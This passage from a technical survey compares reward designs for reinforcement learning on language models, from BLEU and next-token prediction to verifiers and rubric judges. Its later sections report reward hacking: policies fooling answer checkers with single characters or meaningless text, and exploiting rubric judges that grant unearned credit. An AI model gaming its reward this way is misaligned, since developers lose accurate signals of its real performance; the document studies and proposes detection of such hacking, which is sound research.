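The starting Llama model had already had one round of supervised training. The random rewards are a valuable control because they had greatly improved a Qwen model's mathematics results. Here they did almost nothing for the larger Qwen model and harmed the smaller one, so the policy did learn from BLEU. Two raters, both again co-authors, compared answers from the Qwen2.5-7B policies trained with BLEU and with the reward model. One judged the BLEU policy's answer at least as good in 67.5% of cases, and the other in 52.5%.

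Two of the trained policies often began their answers with stock phrases. The 7-billion-parameter policy trained with BLEU began 27% of its answers with "Certainly!". Fewer than 1% of the references contain that phrase, so copying them can't explain it. The policy trained with the reward model began 35% of its answers with "Sure!". Chang and colleagues think GRPO amplified a slight tendency already in Qwen.

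Chang and colleagues also found that a BERTScore reward worked about as well as BLEU, which seems to contradict the PrefBERT study, where BERTScore made a Qwen model worse. The starting points probably explain much of the difference. Li and colleagues started from Qwen2.5-Instruct, which Alibaba had already trained thoroughly, and imitating their references made it worse, whereas imitation improved Chang and colleagues' models, which had little or no such training. None of Chang and colleagues' policies performed as well as the developers' own versions. A similarity reward can help while the references are better than what the policy writes, but it makes the policy worse once the policy writes better than the references. A short supervised run on the references is an easy way to find out which situation applies.

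Using BLEU and limiting answers to 512 tokens probably also helped. BLEU penalizes both missing and surplus text, while recall penalizes only missing text, and the limit kept any reward from making answers much longer. However, BLEU scores agreed poorly with human judgments on mathematics, where the same result can be written in many ways.

### A similarity bonus on top of a correctness check

When a task has checkable answers, a developer might try to combine a similarity reward with a correctness reward. Kansal and Jha (2026) tried this in *Knowledge Graphs are Implicit Reward Models*, using the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 on multiple-choice medical questions. One reward gave a point for the correct option. The other added the word overlap between the policy's reasoning and a stronger model's, which is the number of distinct words that appear in both divided by the number that appear in either.

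| Training questions | Correctness only | Correctness and overlap |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 69.4% | 68.0% |
| 10,000 | 67.6% | 65.7% |
| 24,660 | 70.2% | 65.8% |

The bonus lowered accuracy every time, most of all in the longest run. Kansal and Jha think the policy learned to imitate the style of the reasoning. Mellgren, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2025) compared three rewards in *Training Language Models to Use Prolog as a Tool*. They also got the highest accuracy from the only reward that left out similarity to a reference program, although the three differed in other ways too.

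The group size may have made the problem worse. Kansal and Jha set GRPO to sample only two answers per question. Unless the two rewards tie, the normalized advantages are always +1 and −1, however small the gap. If one answer is right and the other wrong, the right one always gets the +1, because the overlap is never more than one point. But if both are right or both are wrong, their correctness rewards tie and the overlap alone determines the update. At the untrained model's accuracy of 65%, that happens in at least 54% of groups. As with step scores for wrong solutions, giving the overlap a smaller weight wouldn't help. A developer would have to discard groups with tied correctness rewards before adding the overlap bonus, as DAPO does with an exact-match reward, or stop dividing by the standard deviation.

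## Predicting the next words: exact token match against looser matches

Similarity rewards need reference answers, which are often scarce or poor. Ordinary text avoids this shortage because a program can cut it at any point and use the words that follow as the reference. Between June 2025 and February 2026, four teams published reinforcement learning methods that do this. They tried rewarding an exact match with the coming text, a match in meaning, a rise in the probability of the true next token, and similarity between a network's internal representations. Their tasks are much more alike than mathematics and news titles are, so the results give a fairer comparison of the rewards.

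### What ordinary training already rewards

Pre-training learns from every position in a text by raising the log-probability of the token that actually comes next. An exact-match reward might seem to do the same thing. Suppose the policy samples one token and earns 1 if it equals the true token x, and 0 otherwise. Averaged over its samples, the policy gradient is

$$\pi_\theta(x)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(x)$$

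This is the ordinary gradient multiplied by the probability of the true token. If that probability is 0.5, exact match gives half the ordinary gradient, and if it is 0.01, a hundredth. Equivalently, ordinary training is reinforcement learning with a reward of 1/π<sub>θ</sub>(x) for the true token, so the reward is larger when the correct token is less likely. *Diversity or Precision?* (2025) also treats the ordinary objective as having a built-in reward, and adjusts that reward to prepare models for later reinforcement learning. For a policy that predicts immediately, exact match is a poor substitute for ordinary training because it gives a smaller gradient, especially where the model has most to learn.

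Reinforcement learning is more useful when the policy reasons before it predicts. The text doesn't contain this reasoning, so ordinary training can't teach it by imitation, but reinforcement learning can reward the reasoning based on the prediction it leads to.

*How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning* (Tsilivis, Malach and colleagues, 2025) shows in a simple case how a check on the last token can teach a model to work in steps. The task is to tell whether a string of 50 bits has an odd or even number of ones. A quarter of the training texts work through the calculation step by step before giving the answer, and the rest give it immediately. After pre-training, the model writes out the steps a quarter of the time and gets the answer right. Otherwise it guesses, and is right half the time. The steps therefore appear in 40% of its correct answers (0.25 out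 of 0.625) but only 25% of all its answers, so rewarding correct answers makes the steps more common. GRPO quickly raised the accuracy of the model's most likely answer from chance to 100%. However, the training texts already contained the steps, so the reward only had to make them more frequent.

### RPT: an exact match at a token boundary

Dong, Dong and colleagues (2025), at Microsoft Research and two Chinese universities, applied this idea to real text in *Reinforcement Pre-Training* (RPT). The policy reads the start of a text, reasons about what comes next and puts its prediction in a box. The reward is 1 if the prediction matches the start of the true continuation byte for byte and ends at one of the continuation's token boundaries, and 0 otherwise.

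In the paper's example, the text stops after "Electric force grows with charge", and the original continues with "size and decreases". If each word is one token, the predictions "size" and "size and" both get a reward of 1. "Siz" gets 0 because no token ends there, and "magnitude" gets 0 even though it would mean the same. The policy can predict several tokens at once because any exact opening of the original continuation is accepted, but a longer prediction gets no extra reward and is more likely to contain a mistake. *MMRPT* (2025) trains models to fill in hidden words in texts that accompany images, using a similar prefix match alongside ordinary exact match.

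Many tokens, such as the last word of a common phrase, are easy to predict without reasoning. If all sampled predictions for a token are right, GRPO provides no training signal. The team therefore used a small model with 1.5 billion parameters to measure the entropy of the next-token probabilities at each position, and dropped the low-entropy positions. Halfway through the 1,000 training steps, the team also turned on dynamic sampling, as in DAPO.

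The policy was a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model that DeepSeek had trained on R1's outputs. The text came from 4,428 competition mathematics problems and their solutions. Training used GRPO with eight sampled predictions at each position and no KL penalty. The table shows how often the predicted token was right on held-out text. Even the easy split leaves out the most predictable tokens.

| Model | Easy | Medium | Hard |
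|---|---|---|---|
| Before RPT, predicting directly | 41.6% | 29.5% | 20.4% |
| Before RPT, reasoning first | 3.3% | 1.7% | 1.4% |
| After RPT, reasoning first | 45.1% | 33.6% | 23.8% |

Most of the rise from 3.3% to 45.1% recovers accuracy the model lost when it had to reason first. Its earlier training was for solving problems rather than predicting how a text continues. Changing only the wording of the prompt moved its initial accuracy between 3% and 6%. The more useful comparison is with direct prediction, where the gain on the easy split is 3.5 points. Reasoning may not account for all of that gain, because the model that predicted directly had not trained on the competition texts.

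RPT also improved problem solving, raising accuracy on 200 mathematics questions from 51.2% to 56.3%. After a further round of reinforcement learning with checked answers, the RPT model reached 58.3% and the original model 52.7%. These differences are uncertain with so few questions, but ordinary next-token training on the same texts clearly did harm. It reduced accuracy to 10.7%, and the further round raised it only to 13.0%. Ordinary training is therefore a weak baseline when the starting model already reasons well.

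Dong and colleagues also tried other rewards. One checked only the first token of the prediction. Another gave a correct first token a reward of 1 and a wrong one the probability the language model assigned to it. This partial credit measures how plausible the wrong token was, not how close it was to the true one. If all eight predictions in a group are wrong, GRPO reinforces the most plausible mistakes. A third version avoided this by giving partial credit only in groups with at least one correct prediction.

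The team reports that these alternatives generally did about as well as the prefix match, but gives no figures. This is probably because exact-match rewards were not very sparse once the policy had learned the task. If the policy is right 30% of the time at a position, 94% of groups of eight predictions contain both right and wrong ones. Before training, only 8.5% to 19% of positions, depending on the prompt, had at least one correct prediction in eight, but this was evidently enough for learning to start.

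### RLPT: a match in meaning

Exact match is impractical when the policy has to predict a whole sentence. *Reinforcement Learning on Pre-Training Data* (RLPT), by Li and colleagues at Tencent, uses a language model to judge whether the predicted sentence means the same as the real one. One example is a puzzle about how many legs a group of animals has, in which the total must leave a remainder of 5 when divided by 7. The real next sentence says that 82 is the only proposed total that does so, and that only Edith can be right. The policy predicted that only Edith's answer meets the condition, so she is right. The two sentences make the same point but share few words in the same order.

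Like a similarity reward, RLPT accepts different wording. But its judge outputs only 1 or 0, so, as with exact match, there is no partial credit.

At first the judge required the prediction to have exactly the same content as the next sentence. Li and colleagues found that this disrupted training because sentences contain very different amounts of information: one may hold a single formula, and another the whole solution to part of a problem. Suppose a text continues "We factor the left side. This gives (x − 2)(x − 3) = 0." If the policy predicts "Factoring the left side gives (x − 2)(x − 3) = 0", it has correctly predicted both sentences, but the strict judge compares this only with the first and gives it 0. If the author had joined the two sentences with a comma, the same prediction would have received 1. The reward depended partly on where the author put a full stop, which the policy could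 not reliably predict by reasoning.

The team then gave the judge several of the following sentences and asked whether the prediction matched the meaning of any opening part of them, as RPT does with exact text. In a test on a 1.7-billion-parameter model, this raised the training reward and the benchmark scores, and reduced the number of prompts for which all eight predictions failed. All eight still failed for most prompts, because a text can continue in many sensible ways and the judge accepts only predictions that match the actual continuation.

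Accepting any opening part may also create a loophole, because a short, safe phrase is more likely to match than a full sentence. The policy's prompt asks for a sentence. The judge's instructions don't require one, but they do tell the judge to reject predictions that simplify or summarize the original. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the policy may learn to exploit the judge. Replacing their 120-billion-parameter judge with models of 1.5 or 1.7 billion parameters lowered the average benchmark score by only 0.2 to 0.6 points, but those runs lasted 128 steps, and policies often need longer to exploit a learned reward.

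The table gives average scores on eight benchmarks of knowledge and mathematics. RLPT and ordinary next-token training both started from the supervised model and used the same collection of text.

| Training | Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen3-8B | Llama-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 29.2 | 42.9 | 34.2 |
| Supervised, on instructions | 40.0 | 58.7 | 33.4 |
| Then ordinary next-token training | 38.5 | 56.9 | 31.3 |
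| Then RLPT | 42.6 | 61.5 | 35.9 |

RLPT scored 2.5 to 2.8 points higher than the supervised model. Its margin over ordinary training was larger, at 4.1 to 4.6 points, because ordinary training had made every model worse.

This gain takes far more compute. For the smallest model, one pass through the text takes 51 GPU-hours with ordinary training and about 26,000 with RLPT, so the team covered only 6% of the text with RLPT. RLPT still did better than ordinary training with the same number of GPU-hours. The team attributes this to forgetting, in which ordinary training on new text erases skills the model already had, so more compute doesn't help.

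### RLP: how much a thought helps

Exact match and a yes-or-no judge both ignore progress that doesn't change the verdict. If the policy's reasoning raises the probability of the true next token from 1% to 30%, the policy will still usually predict something else and earn nothing. Hatamizadeh, Akter and colleagues (2025), in *RLP*, reward the rise in probability itself. For a chain of thought c before the true next token x, the reward is

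$$r(c)=\log p_\theta(x\mid s,c)-\log \bar p_\phi(x\mid s)$$

Here s is the text so far, p<sub>θ</sub> is the policy's prediction after reasoning, and p̄<sub>φ</sub> is the prediction of a second copy of the network, which does not reason. In the example, the reward is ln 30, or 3.4. A thought that halves the probability gets a reward of −0.69. The team calls this an information-gain reward. Averaged over the text, it equals how much the thought lowers the ordinary pre-training loss relative to the second copy. The reward requires no judge, and it gives unequal scores even within a group of unhelpful thoughts.

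The second copy follows the policy slowly. After each update, its weights become 99.9% of their old values plus 0.1% of the policy's. Hatamizadeh and colleagues argue that a frozen copy would fall too far behind the policy to give a useful comparison, while one that always matched it would push the reward towards zero and encourage degenerate strategies. They intend the delay to reduce reward hacking.

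In the algorithm they print, however, the copy has no effect on the updates. The policy writes a group of thoughts at each position, and as in GRPO, the advantage of each depends on how its reward compares with the group mean. All the thoughts in a group have the same second term in their rewards, so it cancels. A frozen copy, or none at all, would lead to the same training. The copy does show whether a thought is better than no thought, which is useful for monitoring a run. But any protection against reward hacking has to come from the log-probability of the true token. (Other methods use the probability of a whole reference answer in a similar way.)

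### Can a thought just name the next word?

*Quiet-STaR* (2024) had earlier trained a model to write a short thought after each token, rewarding thoughts that helped it predict the text that followed. Dong and colleagues warn that a policy tends to hack this kind of reward by repeating the target token in its reasoning, which may harm the model, and they give this as a reason to reward correct predictions instead. They give no measurements, and *Quiet-STaR* reports better reasoning and meaningful thoughts, so it is unclear how serious the problem was.

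With a log-probability reward, a thought that names a word at random loses on average. The network can copy the named word, making it much more likely without any real reasoning, but a wrong guess loses more than a right guess gains. Suppose two words are equally likely to come next, and a thought raises the probability of one to 0.9 and lowers the other to 0.1. The reward is ln(0.9/0.5), or +0.59, if the named word is right, and ln(0.1/0.5), or −1.61, if it is wrong. The average is −0.51, worse than the 0 for leaving the probabilities alone. Naming a word improves the average reward only if the thought contains a good reason to expect that word, or if the true word has leaked into the thought.

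Exact match also lets the policy guess without reasoning. In RPT, such a guess earns the full point if it is right and loses nothing if it is wrong. Exact match does ensure that the policy can't earn the point without producing the right word.

### Results of RLP, and a disagreement between teams

Hatamizadeh and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B with RLP on a billion tokens of text, applying the reward at only one random position in each document. The average score on mathematics and science benchmarks rose from 30.3% to 36.0%, compared with 30.9% after ordinary training on the same text. After all the models received the same further training, the RLP model scored 42.5%, compared with 39.9% for the one with ordinary training.

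RLP uses much more compute per token of text, so another comparison gave both methods equal compute. RLP on 170 million tokens reached an average of 43.4%, while ordinary training on 6 billion tokens reached 38.0%. This comparison is better evidence for the method because ordinary training improved the model here instead of damaging it.

The most striking result came from a 12-billion-parameter model, whose average rose from 42.8% to 61.3% with RLP. But after the usual later training, its lead over the version without RLP shrank from 18.5 points to 2.8, so later training apparently provides much of the initial gain anyway.

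Scores also depended on how long the thoughts could be. The 1.7-billion-parameter model averaged 42.2% with a limit of 2,048 tokens but 11.5% with a limit of 64, far below its 34.0% before training. Adding a KL penalty slightly lowered the results.

Hatamizadeh et al. and Li et al. compared their methods with RPT on Qwen3-1.7B. They used different benchmarks, so scores are comparable only within a row.

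| Comparison | RPT | RLP | RLPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hatamizadeh and colleagues, same amount of text | 41.7 | 43.4 | not tested |
| Hatamizadeh and colleagues, same compute | 35.7 | 42.9 | not tested |
| Li and colleagues | 39.0 | 37.6 | 42.6 |

In each team's comparison, its own method scored highest. In Tencent's, RPT finished a point below the supervised model it had started from. Tencent took the RLP score from the original paper, whose model had not had this supervised training, so the comparison doesn't show that RLP is worse than RPT. NVIDIA's comparison is cleaner because the team trained both models itself, and it suggests that a model learns more from the same compute with the graded reward. But the methods also differ in how they choose positions and in what the policy has to write, so the reward may not explain the whole gap.

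RLP's graded reward also takes unusually little compute. Once the policy has written a thought, scoring the true token takes one more pass through the network. Other dense rewards need much more compute. *Are Dense Rewards Worth Their Tokens in GRPO?* (2026) tested step scores that, like VinePPO's, come from sampled continuations. The continuations made up 91% of all generated tokens. On a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, this reward was ahead of plain GRPO after the same number of updates, but 14.3 points behind after the same number of generated tokens.

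### REFINE: token match against similar hidden states

*Reinforced Fast Weights via Next-Sequence Prediction* (Hwang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct comparison. Its method, REFINE, trains language models that compress everything they have read into a fixed-size memory, whereas an ordinary model keeps a record of every earlier token. At eight positions in each text, chosen to favor places where the model is uncertain, it writes the next five tokens without reasoning first.

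The researchers compared two rewards for these tokens:

$$R_{\text{match}}=\frac15\sum_{j=1}^{5}\mathbf 1[\hat x_j=x_j],\qquad R_{\text{sim}}=\frac15\sum_{j=1}^{5}\cos(\hat h_j,h_j)$$

The predicted and true tokens are x̂<sub>j</sub> and x<sub>j</sub>. The vectors ĥ<sub>j</sub> and h<sub>j</sub> are their hidden states, the network's last-layer representations of them. The match term is 1 if the two tokens are the same and 0 otherwise.

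Hwang and colleagues call the token match a binary reward, but its average over five tokens can take six values, from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.2. The experiment therefore compares two graded rewards. The averaged token match is much less sparse than a true exact match on all five tokens. If the policy gets each token right 40% of the time, independently of the others, the token match averages 0.4, but all five tokens are right only about 1% of the time.

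Token match is also strict about position. If the true text is "loved every minute of it" and each word is one token, "enjoyed every minute of it" scores 0.8, but "really loved every minute of" scores 0 because the extra word shifts all the others. Hidden-state similarity gave the "enjoyed" version 0.96. When the true text was "screen washer fluid are", it gave 0.92 to the nonsensical "screen washer software are" and only 0.82 to "screen washer fluids". Counted by words, token match would also prefer the nonsensical version, so both rewards can favor matching grammar over matching sense.

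The table shows average scores on 12 tasks from LongBench, a benchmark of question answering, summarization and code completion with long inputs. All REFINE runs also included the ordinary next-token loss.

| Training | LaCT-760M | DeltaNet-1.3B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 13.1 | 14.2 |
| Ordinary next-token training | 13.5 | 15.7 |
| Ordinary, with at least as much compute as REFINE | 14.7 | 16.8 |
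| REFINE, token match | 16.6 | 16.5 |
| REFINE, sum of both rewards | 16.8 | 16.8 |
| REFINE, hidden-state similarity | 16.9 | 17.0 |

Hidden-state similarity scored highest on both models, but only by 0.3 and 0.5 points. The smallest of the 12 tasks has 56 examples, so two more perfect answers on that task alone would raise the average by 0.3 points. The choice of positions mattered more, as choosing them at random instead of favoring uncertain ones lowered the score by 0.7 points on one model and 1.1 on the other. On DeltaNet, token match scored slightly below ordinary training with enough compute.

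The order reversed when the researchers trained a model on the prompt just before it answered. Token match then scored 18.0 on LaCT and 17.9 on DeltaNet, compared with 17.5 and 17.6 for hidden-state similarity. They argue that the model needs to memorize the text in front of it at this stage, while earlier training should help it generalize to other texts. This is plausible, since answering a question about a document often requires an exact name or number. But these gaps are just as small, and the main support for the explanation is that both models show the same pattern.

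REFINE's use of GRPO may also have hidden a larger difference between the rewards. It samples one continuation at each position and compares rewards across different positions in the same text. A mediocre continuation of an easy phrase can therefore get a positive advantage, while a good continuation of a difficult phrase gets a negative one. Sampling several continuations at each position would test the rewards more cleanly but would take more compute.

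*Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026) compared two rewards on the simpler task of producing a target string. One required an exact match. The other was a graded reward based on edit distance, the minimum number of characters that must be inserted, deleted or replaced to turn one string into another. In one test, earlier training had discouraged the model from producing the targets. It never produced an exact match with either reward, but its average graded reward rose to about 0.6, so it learned to get closer. A model without that earlier training produced fewer exact matches when trained on the graded reward than on exact match, probably because near misses already earned most of the graded reward. If a ten-character answer loses 0.1 points for each error, correcting the last error adds only 0.1 points to the graded reward, but a full point to the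 exact-match reward.

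## Judging free-form answers: programs, language-model checkers and rubrics

In next-word prediction, the policy has to predict the exact wording of the reference. But in medicine or physics, a correct answer can take many forms, and some questions have no single correct answer. DeepSeek avoided this problem in R1's reasoning training by using only questions whose answers a program could check. Developers who want to train on other questions need a more flexible verifier, and every kind they have tried makes mistakes.

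### Two kinds of mistake

A verifier can reject a correct answer or accept a wrong one. Let ρ₋ be the share of correct answers it rejects and ρ₊ the share of wrong answers it accepts. A correct answer then earns 1 − ρ₋ on average, and a wrong answer earns ρ₊. The difference between them is

$$J=1-\rho_+-\rho_-$$

The advantage subtracts the average reward, so this difference drives learning. J is 1 for a perfect verifier and 0 for a coin toss. If J is negative, training favors wrong answers.

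Rejecting correct answers makes the reward sparser. Suppose a policy solves a problem 10% of the time. With a perfect verifier, 57% of groups of eight answers contain both accepted and rejected answers. If the verifier rejects half of the correct answers at random, only 34% do. The rejections are often not random, though. If the reference answer is written in an unusual form, the verifier may reject every correct answer to that problem, so the policy learns nothing from it.

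A verifier that accepts wrong answers does the most harm when the policy can learn to trigger the error. *Checking the Checkers*, which reviews 58 studies of verifier errors, describes a run in which researchers reversed the rewards for 40% of the questions. The policy still reached 72.0% on MATH-500, compared with 75.9% when the rewards were correct. In another experiment on arithmetic, the verifier accepted correct answers and any answer that contained the word "python". Accuracy ended at 0.6%, compared with 85.6% with a sound verifier.

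GRPO makes such a loophole easy to learn. If the verifier accepts one wrong answer in a group of 64 and rejects the other 63, the accepted answer gets an advantage of +7.9, the same as a lone correct answer would. J doesn't reveal this risk, because a verifier that is almost always right can still make one mistake that the policy can repeat.

### Rules that reject correct answers

Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *From Accuracy to Robustness*, measured both kinds of mistake in verifiers and then trained policies with those verifiers. They tested three widely used programs for checking mathematical answers. One mainly compares strings, while the other two also interpret mathematical notation and so can recognize many equivalent formulas. The researchers used GPT-4o's verdicts as the reference, and these agreed closely with those of two human judges on a sample of 1,000 answers.

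The table shows the share of correct answers that each program accepted. The answers came from a 32-billion-parameter model that DeepSeek trained on R1's outputs.

| Questions | String comparison | Qwen-Math | Hugging Face |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 92% | 95% | 95% |
| DeepScaleR | 86% | 94% | 94% |
| ORZ-Math | 89% | 94% | 95% |
| Skywork-OR1 | 78% | 86% | 88% |
| General science | 35% | 58% | 47% |

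At least 98% of the answers the programs accepted were correct. The programs' weakness was rejecting correct answers. In one case, the reference was π/4 and the policy wrote 45°, which is the same angle. In another, the policy wrote out the formula for a binomial coefficient instead of using its symbol.

Huang and colleagues emphasize that the rules rejected 14% of correct answers in mathematics, which is the average for string comparison. The other two programs rejected only 7% to 8%, so better rules prevent about half of these errors. They help much less in general science, where even the best program rejected 42% of correct answers.

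The programs also wrongly rejected more answers from stronger models, which solve harder problems with more complicated answers. A program that works well at the start of training may therefore become less reliable as the model improves.

### A more accurate checker that trained a worse policy

A language model can recognize that 45° and π/4 are equal without a special rule, but small models make mistakes on easy comparisons. A 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model used alone accepted only about 76% of correct mathematical answers, a smaller share than any of the programs accepted.

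Huang and colleagues therefore used a hybrid in which the Hugging Face program checks each answer first and the model checks only the answers that the program rejects. The hybrid accepted 96% of correct answers, up from 93% for the program alone, and about 98% of the answers it accepted were correct.

The team also fine-tuned the 1.5-billion-parameter model on about 20,000 of its own judgements that agreed with GPT-4o's. A third hybrid used general-verifier, a model of the same size that other researchers had trained to compare answers. Huang and colleagues then used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-7B with each of these checkers. The table gives results from the best point in each run. The columns for the first two training sets, both mathematical, show average scores on six mathematics benchmarks. The last column shows accuracy on GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions.

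| Checker | Correct math answers accepted | DeepScaleR | Skywork-OR1 | General science |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | – | 41.0 | 41.0 | 36.4 |
| Rules only | 93% | 55.0 | 58.7 | 41.4 |
| Rules and untuned model | 96% | 57.3 | not tested | not tested |
| Rules and general-verifier | 99% | 57.0 | 60.6 | 45.0 |
| Rules and the team's fine-tuned model | 97% | 55.6 | 55.5 | 35.9 |

The untuned model raised the average score by 2.3 points and increased training time by 25.7%. The fine-tuned model recognized slightly more correct answers but produced worse policies. On two of the three training sets, the policy trained with it did worse than the one trained with rules alone.

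The policy had learned to fool the checker. At regular intervals, the team sampled answers to 1,000 training questions and had GPT-4o judge them. On DeepScaleR, the training reward and the reward based on GPT-4o's verdicts agreed until about step 450. Then the training reward jumped, while the GPT-4o reward fell steeply. Most of the answers that fooled the checker were a single character or a long stretch of meaningless text. On the general science questions, the two rewards diverged after about 200 steps.

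The team then tested the checkers with 13 kinds of worthless answer. The untuned model accepted single symbols 24% of the time and meaningless text 21%, yet no policy exploited these weaknesses during training. Huang and colleagues suspect that their policies were too weak. That doesn't fully explain it, since a policy that started from the same model found both tricks against the fine-tuned checker, even though fine-tuning had halved the checker's acceptance of meaningless text. Chance may partly determine whether a policy finds a trick often enough for GRPO to reinforce it.

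Checkers that give only a verdict were much harder to fool than those that write out their reasoning first. One such checker, xVerify-3B, accepted about 1% or less of the main kinds of worthless answer. When the team used it in training, its rewards stayed within 0.004 of those based on GPT-4o's verdicts. The researchers think checkers that write out their reasoning are easier to fool because a misleading answer can steer that reasoning towards the wrong verdict.

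Large language-model judges, like small checkers, can be led to accept empty answers. Retraining helps, but the evidence is limited. According to *Checking the Checkers*, one team added incomplete solutions, labeled as wrong, to a judge's training data. This reduced its acceptance of known worthless answers to 0.1%, but the team did not test the judge in reinforcement learning. Another team retrained a judge on inputs that had fooled it, then used it in GRPO. Over ten runs, the average number of wrongly accepted answers fell from 655 to 42, and the retrained judge prevented all eight collapses that had occurred across two data sets. But a new search found inputs that fooled the retrained judges 9% to 31% of the time.

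### Criteria written for each question

Some answers need more than a verdict of right or wrong. A good medical answer may have to give the correct dose, explain the choice and warn about a risk. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, give the judge a rubric, a list of criteria written for that one question. The judge decides whether the answer meets each criterion, and the reward is

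$$r(x,y)=\frac{\sum_j w_j\,c_j(x,y)}{\sum_j w_j}$$

where c<sub>j</sub> is 1 if the answer meets criterion j and 0 otherwise, and w<sub>j</sub> is the criterion's weight. With a single criterion, "the answer equals the reference", this is an exact-match reward.

The team used weights of 1.0 for essential criteria, 0.7 for important ones, 0.3 for optional ones and 0.9 for avoiding a likely error. One of the team's questions is how much sodium bicarbonate a patient should receive in the first four hours. The reference answer is to give only about 150 milliequivalents at first, out of a calculated total of 780, because rapid correction is risky.

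Suppose one answer calculates the total correctly but recommends giving the full amount, which is unsafe. A second answer recommends 150 mEq and explains why, but doesn't show any calculation.

| Criterion | Weight | Unsafe answer | Safe answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses the correct formula | 1.0 | yes | no |
| Recommends about 150 mEq | 1.0 | no | yes |
| Explains the partial correction | 0.7 | no | yes |
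| Shows the calculation and then notes the lower dose | 0.7 | no | no |
| Uses the patient's data accurately | 0.7 | yes | no |
| Interprets the test result | 0.3 | yes | no |
| Does not overlook the risk of overcorrection | 0.9 | no | yes |
| Reward | | 0.38 | 0.49 |

The safe answer wins narrowly. If the judge also credits the unsafe answer for showing the calculation, even though that answer never notes the lower dose, its score rises to 0.51 and it wins. In a weighted sum, several minor strengths can outweigh a dangerous error.

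Gunjal and colleagues also tried a version without the formula, in which the judge read the whole rubric and gave the answer a single rating from 1 to 10. This version worked best overall. The table shows how policies based on Qwen2.5-7B scored on 1,000 conversations from HealthBench, a medical benchmark with criteria written by physicians. All the rewards in the table are ratings from 1 to 10.

| Training | HealthBench score |
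|---|---|
| Imitating expert answers | 20.4% |
| Judge's rating, no rubric | 23.9% |
| Judge's rating, with a reference answer | 31.7% |
| Rubric that a model wrote without a reference | 32.0% |
| Rubric that a model wrote from a reference | 35.9% |
| Rubric that physicians wrote | 34.8% |

Much of the gain comes from using a reference answer to write the rubric. A rubric that a model wrote without one was barely better than showing the judge a reference answer and no rubric. The weights mattered less. In a separate comparison, removing the importance labels raised the score from 37.2% to 38.8%, while keeping only the essential criteria lowered it to 34.9%.

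These scores favor the rubric methods because HealthBench itself uses rubrics. GPT-4o-mini was also the judge in both training and testing, so a policy that learned to exploit its mistakes could have scored well in both. GPQA-Diamond provides more independent evidence because its questions are multiple-choice. Training with rubrics improved on plain ratings by up to 7% in relative terms on GPQA-Diamond, compared with up to 31% on HealthBench.

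### Credit for criteria the answer doesn't meet

*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) tested whether policies exploit rubric judges. The team, also at Scale AI and including several of the same people, trained policies with either GPT-4o-mini or the stronger GPT-OSS-120B as the judge, using a weighted sum of criteria as the reward. Three frontier models from different developers then graded the same answers with the same rubrics.

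Before training, GPT-4o-mini gave unearned credit in 10.3% of its verdicts on medical criteria and 19.8% of those on science criteria. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 4.8% and 5.5%. Every 25 steps, the researchers then checked the criteria for which the policy had newly received credit. They counted a credit as wrong only if all three frontier models rejected it.

With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, the share of new medical credits that were wrong rose from 39% to 65% during training, and the share in science rose from 63% to 75%. With the stronger judge, the wrong share stayed between 15% and 28% and did not trend upward. Part of the rise may reflect fewer real improvements as training went on. But the medical policy trained with GPT-4o-mini also lost a quarter of its HealthBench gain between steps 200 and 450, while the policy trained with the stronger judge was still improving.

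The wrong credits fall into three groups. In 36% of cases, the criterion had several parts and the answer met only some of them, as with the unsafe answer in the bicarbonate example. In 35%, the judge credited something that the answer only implied or left out. In the remaining 29%, the answer mentioned a related idea or the general topic but not the specific point. The stronger judge made the same kinds of mistake in nearly the same proportions, but about a seventh as often.

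A better judge doesn't fix a poor rubric, however. Frontier models that used the rubrics preferred the policy trained with the stronger judge over the original model. But *Checking the Checkers* reports that judges that weren't given the rubrics preferred the original model on 78.4% of prompts. Training had made the answers more complete but less accurate, concise and relevant. None of the criteria had a negative weight, so adding claims could earn credit and rarely lost any. Policies rewarded for recall had written too many criticisms for the same reason.

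*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) models a judge's score as the sum of true quality, bias and random noise. Under GRPO, a bias can affect what the policy learns only if it favors some answers over others. According to *Checking the Checkers*, the researchers planted eight biases in judges, and policies exploited six of them after 68 to 478 steps.

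Several teams have proposed ways to detect or reduce this. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) compares the training judge with a stronger one every 20 steps and treats a widening gap between their scores as a sign of reward hacking. To reduce the hacking, it randomly leaves out some of the criteria at each step, so the rubric keeps changing. This should make it harder for the policy to tailor answers to particular criteria, but it can't stop a judge from giving credit too easily on the criteria that remain. *RubricArmor* (2026) instead repairs faults in the rubrics before training.

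Mahmoud and colleagues also found a warning sign that doesn't require a second judge. They put the rubric in the policy's prompt, sampled answers, and measured how much less likely the policy would be to write those answers without the rubric. This gap narrows as the policy learns to meet the criteria unprompted. In all four main runs, the gap was smallest within 100 steps of the point where the scores from the three frontier models peaked. The training judge's score was still at or near its highest at the end of every run, so it gave no reason to stop training.

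### The probability of the reference answer

Another way to avoid an unreliable judge is to compute the reward without one. The policy writes its reasoning, a program appends the reference answer, and the reward depends on the probability the policy assigns to that answer. RLP uses a similar reward for reasoning written before the next word of a text. *Reinforcing General Reasoning without Verifiers* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2025) derives its version, VeriFree, from exact match.

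Suppose the policy has written reasoning z about question x and is about to give its answer y. With y* as the reference, the average exact-match reward over all the answers it might give is

$$\sum_y \pi_\theta(y\mid x,z)\,\mathbf 1[y=y^*]=\pi_\theta(y^*\mid x,z)$$

VeriFree uses this probability as the reward. On average, this leads to the same update as exact match, with less noise. Suppose the reference answer has a probability of 20% after one piece of reasoning and 5% after another. If the policy samples one answer after each, exact match gives both pieces of reasoning a reward of 0 in 76% of cases, while VeriFree always gives them 0.20 and 0.05.

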